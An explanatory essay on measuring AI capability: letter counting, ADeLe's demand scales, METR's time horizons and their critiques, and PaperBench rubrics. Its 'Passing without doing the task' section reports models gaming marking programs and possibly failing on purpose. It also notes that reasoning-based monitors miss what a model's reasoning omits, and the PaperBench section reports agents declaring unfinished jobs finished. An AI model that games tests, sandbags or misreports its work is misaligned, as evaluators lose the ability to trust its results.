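Reasoning usually made little difference. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many output tokens. They suggest that written notes don't help because the items are identical, so a model that writes "50 so far" cannot find its place in the string again.

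Accuracy typically falls abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity. Some wrong answers are round numbers that have little to do with the true count, and others are off by a fixed round amount. Of the 47 mistakes Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. Models that lose count are also more likely to break the instruction to reply with a single number, often by returning nothing.

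A benchmark made only of 100-item strings would make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. A model that can handle strings of up to 80 items would get almost everything wrong, and one that can handle up to 120 would get almost everything right. If the benchmark measured the longest string a model can handle, the same improvement would appear as a step from 80 to 120, and a developer could have followed the earlier steps from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 60.

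The idea also works with pictures. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots models could count with about 80% reliability. The limit was 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a confidence interval of 100 to 200.

### Fresh items and no fixed ceiling

If a model counts 3,000 items correctly, the tester can try 4,000 without writing a new question or finding an expert to check the answer. The practical limit on the number of items is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but the median model in the study stopped counting correctly after using only 0.045% of it.

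The program can also change the letter or the separator, so a model cannot rely on memorised answers. A developer could still train a model on the task itself, since generating millions of practice strings is as easy as generating a test. A high capacity after such training might show only that the model had practised counting. Several of the newest models count worse than older ones, so there is little sign of such training so far.

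Changing the symbols can change the test's difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and differences between combinations explained 6%. For six open models with similar capacities, the figures were 39% and 30%. The test can therefore distinguish a strong counter from a weak one with almost any symbols, but comparing models with similar capacities requires using the same string format.

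Small differences in capacity may also be noise. Repeated scans of one model usually agree to within several percent, but a single scan can differ from the others by 20% to 30%. In single scans, two models appeared to lose 36% and 28% of their capacity when they also had to apply a rule to a row of numbers. After five scans each, the loss was no larger than with control tasks.

### What counting says about other work

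The median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, but the leading models did not follow this trend. Capacity fell by about three quarters from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's highest scorer on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026, had a capacity of 317, about half that of Claude Opus 4. Anyone who used counting to track general ability would conclude that Anthropic's models had become much worse.

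Capacity correlates only weakly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam (0.24) and SWE-bench Verified (0.31). It correlates more strongly with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Across 24 models, this correlation was 0.74 after accounting for general capability as measured by the Epoch index. Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks, but it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

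Whether counting helps predict time horizons is less clear. Adding counting capacity to the Epoch index improved predictions by an estimated 0.06 in R², with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.30. Dai and Fan originally concluded that all models lacked "open-ended logical generalization". In the revised study, they claim only that counting may measure an ability to keep track of a task in which every step matters, and they say they have not shown that an agent needs to count well.

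An agent that can run code could also count the items in a string with one line of Python. But it would first have to copy the string into the program, and the two models Dai and Fan tested made copying errors after a few hundred items. Software that passed the original file directly to the program would avoid these errors.

### Rating tasks on 18 scales

Only length makes a counting item harder, but most tasks are difficult in several ways at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scales that describe these demands separately. The paper's test collection is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

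Each item gets 18 ratings, usually from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning 5 or higher. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people believe. Five are for areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The last two are for how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. An extra rating shows how hard the answer is to guess.

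Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A question about where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The rating for time accounts for difficulty that comes from the amount of work in an item. For example, an item that requires correct answers to ten easy sums is harder than an item with one, but it doesn't require more advanced mathematics.

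For each scale, the researchers wrote a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of it. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings matched the common ratings well, with an average agreement of 0.86 out of 1.

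To measure a model's level of natural-science knowledge, Zhou and colleagues select items that have no other demand rated higher than natural science. They plot the model's success rate against the items' natural-science ratings and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's level is the rating at which it succeeds half of the time, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The model solved 62% of the 3,785 items used for this estimate. If someone added 500 copies of the level-5 items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. Results from other models don't change the scale either, because the levels come from written descriptions. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team presents this as an advantage over the Epoch index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. But the estimate is stable only if new level-5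 items are about as hard as the old ones, which a rubric cannot guarantee.

### What the profiles show

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from Babbage-002, which solved 10% of the items, to OpenAI's o1, which solved 84%. A model's 18 levels form its ability profile. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better on logic and mathematics, as expected, but also on identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 items.

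The ratings can also help explain why people disagree about whether models can reason. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the project, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

Many benchmarks also test something other than what their designers say. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers claimed to measure with those the benchmarks actually measured. The best match was SciBench, where 40% of the abilities on either list appeared on both. For nine benchmarks, the two lists had no abilities in common. A benchmark can fail this check because it covers too narrow a range of difficulty levels, so a lack of overlap doesn't mean that its items are unrelated to their stated subject.

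### Two models with the same accuracy

An invented example shows what a profile adds to an accuracy score. Model A has level 5 in science knowledge and level 3 in logic, while Model B has level 3 in science knowledge and level 5 in logic. Both take a test where half of the items require science at level 4 and logic at level 1, and the other half require science at level 1 and logic at level 4.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of meeting a demand at its own level, 88% if the demand is one level lower, 98% if it is two levels lower, and 12% if it is one level higher. The model must meet both of an item's demands to solve it, so the chances multiply. Model A solves about 86% of the science items and 12% of the logic items. Model B has these percentages reversed, so both models score 49% overall.

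| New task | Science needed | Logic needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a rare mineral from test results | 4 | 2 | 78% | 12% |
| Schedule experiments under many constraints | 2 | 4 | 12% | 78% |
| Design an experiment to tell two rare minerals apart | 4 | 4 | 10% | 10% |

Someone who knew only the accuracy scores would expect both models to succeed about half the time on each of the three tasks. A laboratory that also had the profiles would choose Model A for the mineral, Model B for the schedule and neither for the experiment. The table also shows that raising Model A's logic from 3 to 4 would increase its chance of success on the schedule from 12% to about 50%.

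### Predicting success on new tasks

ADeLe makes its predictions with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, rather than by multiplying chances this way. Zhou and colleagues trained one forest for each model to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether the model would solve it. They compared this approach with a fine-tuned Llama model and a random forest that uses word embeddings, both of which work from the text of the question.

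The table gives the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen item the model solved than on one it failed. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1.

| Items to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
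| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the other methods lose more of their accuracy. ADeLe's probabilities also differed less from actual success rates there, by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for fine-tuned Llama.

Predictions were worse for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of very difficult items. This shortage also makes estimates of high ability uncertain. Every fitted curve assumes that success falls to zero at level 20, so when a model still solves many level-5 items, its estimated ability depends partly on that assumption. Although the scales have no maximum in principle, the collection of items has a ceiling. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second rubric to divide the items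 now rated 5 into levels from 5 to 10.

Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to come from the preprint, which reports a score for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. These scores measure how well the method ranks items, not the share of its predictions that are correct.

The 18 scales may also measure fewer than 18 separate abilities. The ratings for forming new concepts closely followed those for logic, for example, and six scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and other work, including *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), has reused its ratings. Independent researchers do not yet seem to have repeated the study's main experiment. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much more capable models and agents, and has asked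 other researchers to help build a new one.

### Whose difficulty the levels measure

ADeLe's designers intended each step up in level to cut the share of the world's population that can solve an item by roughly a factor of ten. Nobody had checked this against human results, so a level 4 item in logic might be much harder or easier than a level 4 item in science. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, a team that includes some of ADeLe's creators, set out to recalibrate the scales with results from school and reasoning tests.

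The people who took those tests do not represent the whole world, so Romero and colleagues used a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They gave the model the actual success rate and a description of the test-takers. They checked the best version of this method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the errors were low. But they had no results from the world's population to check against.

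Such estimates may be less reliable when a model has less information. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' judgements of how difficult exam questions were with how difficult students found them. The rank correlation was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. Models agreed more with one another than with the student data, so averaging several AI raters might not remove the error.

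An item's difficulty for people may not match its difficulty for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used spelling puzzles that about 10,000 people had attempted, and found correlations of only 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and how often models missed an answer. The mismatch is more extreme for counting. A patient person with a pencil can count 700 letters, but no model in Dai and Fan's study could do so reliably. ADeLe would probably give such an item low ratings for knowledge and logic, so a profile based on those abilities would wrongly predict that models could solve it.

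Defining difficulty by models' own results has problems too. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to read a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. As they trained a small mathematics model, human difficulty labels became easier to read, while difficulty estimated from other models' performance became harder. They conclude that human labels provide a steadier signal as models improve, but the training result comes from only one model.

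ADeLe's difficulty ratings are useful if they predict which tasks a model will solve, even if they don't perfectly match how difficult people find those tasks. But a claim that a model reasons at a level only one person in a thousand reaches also requires the ratings to be calibrated to human performance.

### Testing for a particular job

Saxon and colleagues doubt that a company can use tests of general abilities to predict whether a model will do a specific job. They give the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist. The mistake could count as a failure of common sense or of rule-following, but the airline could not have used a high score on a general test of either to predict whether its chatbot would stick to its discount policy.

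One suggestion is to generate a test for an airline's chatbot from the airline's policy. An expert writes down the rules, and a second model plays difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller in a panic or someone trying to trick the chatbot into giving a discount. A program then checks whether each reply breaks a rule. The airline can produce new conversations whenever it changes the model or the policy.

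Such a test would be much closer to real work than counting letters, but it would not automatically have levels of difficulty. A larger share of conversations without mistakes could mean a better chatbot or easier customers. To measure progress over several years, the designers would have to find something that reliably makes a conversation harder, such as the number of rules that apply at once, and define it the same way whenever they generate new customers.

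## Grading tasks by how long they take people

Human working time can grade almost any kind of task. An airline could make its chatbot test harder by adding rules, but the number of rules couldn't be used to compare a programming task with a web search. METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's rate of progress, has used working time since 2025 to express models' abilities in minutes and hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

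### From timed tasks to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. They designed 66 to take people only seconds. Most of the rest came from HCAST, a set of programming tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and a few came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. The tasks range from answering a question about a programming language's syntax, which takes a few seconds, to fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, which takes about 30 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

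METR pays skilled programmers to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, the task's length is 1 hour, while the ordinary average would be 70 minutes. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 version, METR had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

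Each model then attempts the tasks on its own, usually several times, with the same instructions and the same marking program. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls with each doubling of t. This is the item response model again, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from other models' results, so the model's ability is also measured in human time. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, because a model that solves one of them will probably solve the others.

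The calculation does not include the time the model takes. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour of human work in five minutes, and the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

### A model with a one-hour horizon

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than an hour, so the right side of the formula is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which gives a 77% chance of success. For an 80% chance, the right side must equal ln(4), or about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes.

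The table compares this model with an improved version whose horizon is two hours.

| Human time | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 98% | 1 |
| 4 minutes | 91% | 95% | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 86% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% | 12 |
| 16 hours | 8% | 14% | 6 |

Every attempt behind these percentages is still scored as a pass or a fail, so a model that does nine tenths of a task gets no credit. Scores can rise gradually because the tasks vary in difficulty. The improvement would barely change the score on a benchmark made only of one-minute tasks, but it would add about 8 points on one with equal numbers of tasks of all six lengths. On that mixed benchmark, the score would keep rising with later improvements as the model's horizon moved towards the longer tasks.

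The S-shaped curve is convenient, but other curves are possible. If a model with a one-hour horizon had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work, its success rate would halve with each additional hour. It would solve 84% of 15-minute tasks but only 6% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes instead of 12. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper recommends treating a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, because it depends on the tasks and on the people who set the human times.

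### Seven months per doubling

In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of just under an hour. Because the shortest tasks take people one second, the scale also covers much weaker models. Lee gives horizons of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-5 is 5,400-fold, or more than 12 doublings.

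From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit does not use release dates, so the steady growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

METR (2026) released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It changed 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and recent progress looked faster in the new estimates.

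| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because older models' horizons fell while newer models' rose. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5 from 138 to 214. The trend for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

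METR also switched testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Checking whether progress has sped up therefore requires comparing doubling times from the same set of tasks. Both sets showed faster growth after 2024 than over the whole period.

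### Too few tasks at the top

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the results fit a wide range of lengths, because the test has no tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate would start to fall.

This happened within weeks of the revision. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, Joel Becker of METR put the estimate at about 14.5 hours and said that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to about 8 or 20. The model seemed to have twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had accelerated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even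 the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

A time horizon can keep rising on the graph after the benchmark has run out of tasks hard enough to test new models, and only the widening uncertainty interval shows the problem. On an ordinary benchmark, the same problem is obvious because scores bunch near 100%.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would take 9,600 hours and cost at least $480,000, even if everyone succeeded. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to do it, because many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. METR had already measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

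### The November 2026 update

In METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the estimated doubling time for horizons was about 3.6 months.

A rough check gives a similar pace. The best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 7 hours. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different tasks, and the January revision had shown how much changing the tasks can alter the estimates.

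METR estimated that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set. Kinniment and colleagues introduced a capability index, MCI, alongside the time horizon. Epoch's index, the best known of this type, can be calculated without knowing how long each task takes people, but Nguyen and Fithian consider its points harder to interpret than hours.

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. To measure models on a scale of human time, METR needs tasks that people can finish but models often can't. These become harder to find as models overtake the people whose times set the scale.

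METR also tested work that a program cannot easily grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were still improving, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

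Progress on hard-to-check tasks is difficult to graph. A horizon of 27 hours comes from thousands of automatic grades, but an expert has to read each evaluation design, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

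### Whose working time it is

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times are too unreliable to support the graph. By Witkin's count, the HCAST tasks in the original study had about three successful timings each. METR recruited most of the programmers through its employees' professional contacts, so they may not represent programmers in general. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although they could earn bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully.

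If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error differed between short and long tasks.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

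- Including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias without more data from METR. If stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average programmer. The graph would then underestimate long horizons relative to short ones, and so understate growth.

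Witkin also thinks some models may have been trained on the answers. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, and Witkin estimated that almost two thirds of those in METR's study carried some risk of contamination. Memorised answers would inflate horizons, and would also make growth look faster if newer models had memorised more of them. Neither the revised human times nor the wider intervals would correct for that.

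### Tidy tasks

A larger part of Witkin's criticism concerns the tasks, and METR agrees with much of it. The original study says its tasks differ from real work because a program can mark them, they involve no other people or agents, a single mistake is penalized in few of them, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features. No model they tested solved more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result.

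That figure describes models from early 2025 and earlier, whose horizons were an hour or less. Messier tasks may also take people longer, so some of the failures may reflect length. Still, readers may take a horizon in hours to mean hours of ordinary work, when the tasks used to measure it are unusually self-contained.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it had little relation to models' success at understanding videos, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically relevant work. When human time doesn't predict which tasks a model will solve, the fitted curve is almost flat and its 50% point has little meaning. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall, but better for some task lengths than others.

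### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of the January version and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all models, that could be steep in some places and almost level in others. A fuller version also gave each task its own difficulty, since one task can be much harder for a model than another that takes people just as long.

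The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for models than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

To check that the flat stretch was not just an effect of a more flexible formula, they fitted the curves to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until they had covered every family. Both new versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

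The reanalysis does not undermine the recent estimates in the same way, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their direct estimates of ability, after rescaling, closely match METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996). METR's graph may therefore show models' relative ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

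The result is more worrying for the future of the measure, because difficulty may not keep following the straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, perhaps because a 60-hour task mostly repeats the same steps, a small improvement could raise the horizon from 30 to 60 hours. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Designers would have to test many models on the longer tasks to distinguish these effects from real changes in the pace of progress.

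### Success half of the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos meant that the model would fail half of the time on tasks that take people that long, but some readers concluded that it could do 16 hours of human work. Anyone who plans to use a model without checking its work needs a stricter threshold. In the earlier example, the model with a one-hour horizon would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 2 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 18 seconds.

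The 50% point is still the easiest to measure, because a pass or fail is most informative when the two are equally likely. Estimating a 99% horizon directly would take far more attempts and almost faultless tasks, since a broken task that nobody can solve would count against every model. The choice of threshold also need not affect the trend. If the slope stays at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. Even Witkin notes that METR found similar growth at 80%.

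For individual models, however, the two horizons can be much further apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.4, while a slope of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 58 minutes. Part of the difference may be noise, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted results on new tasks better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

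A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still pass some of them consistently and fail others consistently. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task repeatedly, it either passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the success rates given by the fitted curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do. A user who learns that a model can do a certain kind of four-hour job may have much better than even odds on the next job of that kind.

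Marcus also argues that METR's tasks have plenty of room left at higher thresholds. This is true at 80%, where Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Graphing the 80% horizon would postpone the problem at the top of the range, but by less than a year at the present pace of doubling.

### Real work inside AI companies

AI companies now publish how often their own agents succeed at real research tasks, so these results can be compared with those on METR's tidier tasks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to estimate the length of task that agents complete with 80% success. This was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The lengths predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's past results were 33 and 41 times as long.

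Several differences could produce such a gap. Real tasks often depend on information that nobody has written down. METR's programmers also start without knowing the code, unlike a company's researchers, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. A task rated at an hour on METR's scale may therefore take someone inside the company only several minutes. But even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- to fourfold gap unexplained.

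Naam also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly than METR's graph predicts. The company figures support this claim less clearly for long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With a slope of 0.6, these gains equal about 1.7 and 2.1 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, which is close to METR's 3.6 months.

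The slope in this calculation comes from an invented example, and the mix of tasks at OpenAI may have changed over those months. Even so, both findings could be right if agents improved quickly on long tasks but kept failing at a similar share of short ones. The 50% horizon would then grow faster than the 80% horizon. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run and serve models. A manager at OpenAI would learn more from those rates than from a single horizon for all research.

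### Passing without doing the task

Every pass counts as evidence of ability when a time horizon is calculated, but models sometimes pass by exploiting the marking program or finding the answer somewhere they should not have looked. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. In the January 2026 revision, METR rewrote or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly marked or easy to exploit.

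If METR counts a pass that relied on a shortcut as a success, its estimate of the model's time horizon will be too long. If METR counts it as a failure, the estimate may be too short, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. One wrong verdict hardly matters among the many short tasks, but a single result among the longest tasks can change the estimate by hours, so one undetected case of cheating there could badly distort it.

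Models might also fail on purpose, which would make their measured horizons too short. METR's review found that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this strategically, and METR has since improved the automated monitors for cheating and deliberate failure. These monitors work partly by reading a model's reasoning, so they are less useful when a developer withholds it or when it leaves out what the model is doing.

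## Giving partial credit on long tasks

Partial credit is a score for the parts of an unfinished task that an agent completed. METR's pass-or-fail marking gives none, even on its longest tasks. Token edit distance gives partial credit for single digits or pieces of words. On long tasks, designers give it for pieces of work, such as a working program or a completed experiment.

### PaperBench's tree of requirements

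*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate published machine-learning research. The benchmark, built at OpenAI, uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent gets a paper and must write the code for its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original researchers' code. It must also supply a script that runs everything. The testers run that script on a fresh machine so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

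Each paper has a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is the whole replication. The designers split it into the paper's main contributions and kept splitting until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. Only these lowest requirements, the leaves, get a grade, and each either passes or fails. They come in three types:

- Code development: the program appears to implement something correctly.
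- Execution: a particular step ran when the testers ran the script.
- Result match: the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Result matches alone could define a successful replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that scores would rise in small steps.

Every requirement has a weight relative to the others in its branch, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

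branch score = Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight)

Repeating this up the tree gives the final score. A made-up rubric with three branches shows how it works:

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Grade | Share of total | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | Model written (3) | Pass | 25% | 25% |
| Method (2) | Data filter written (1) | Fail | 8.3% | 0 |
| Main experiment (3) | Code written (1) | Pass | 12.5% | 12.5% |
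| Main experiment (3) | Experiment ran (1) | Pass | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Main experiment (3) | Result matches (2) | Fail | 25% | 0 |
| Extra experiment (1) | Code written (1) | Fail | 4.2% | 0 |
| Extra experiment (1) | Experiment ran (1) | Fail | 4.2% | 0 |
| Extra experiment (1) | Result matches (2) | Fail | 8.3% | 0 |

The method branch scores 75%, the main experiment 50% and the extra experiment zero, so the total is (2 × 75% + 3 × 50% + 0) / 6 = 50%, although the agent passed only three of the eight leaves. If a later model also matched the main result, it would score 75%. Splitting "model written" into ten smaller requirements would not change its branch's share of the total, but it would give writing the model much more weight in a plain count of passed leaves.

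The 20 real rubrics have 8,316 leaves: 3,674 for code, 4,076 for execution and 566 for results. Two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's original authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves and the largest 1,963. Because the benchmark's main score is a simple average over papers, a leaf in the smallest rubric counts about 28 times as much, on average, as one in the largest.

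### How accurate the judge model is

Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, as the judge. For each leaf, it receives the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, and grades the attempt as pass or fail on that requirement.

PaperBench compares its language-model judge's grades with human grades for attempts to replicate five papers. The judge scored 0.83 on F1, which penalises both undeserved passes and missed ones. A perfect judge would score 1, and random marking scored 0.49. Grading one attempt cost about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human expert.

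The judge was most reliable on result matches, with an F1 of 0.94. It scored 0.82 on execution and only 0.72 on code, where models earned nearly all their credit. Even so, it can't have passed unmet requirements freely. If it had wrongly passed 17% of them, an attempt that met none would have scored 17%, yet three of the models tested averaged below 5%.

### The first scores and the human comparison

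Agents had up to 12 hours per paper. In one setup they could stop whenever they chose, and most models stopped early, often after declaring the job finished. In the other they had to work until time ran out and were prompted to take one step at a time. The table gives the share of available credit they earned.

| Agent | Total | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free to stop | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
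| o1, free to stop | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, full time | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
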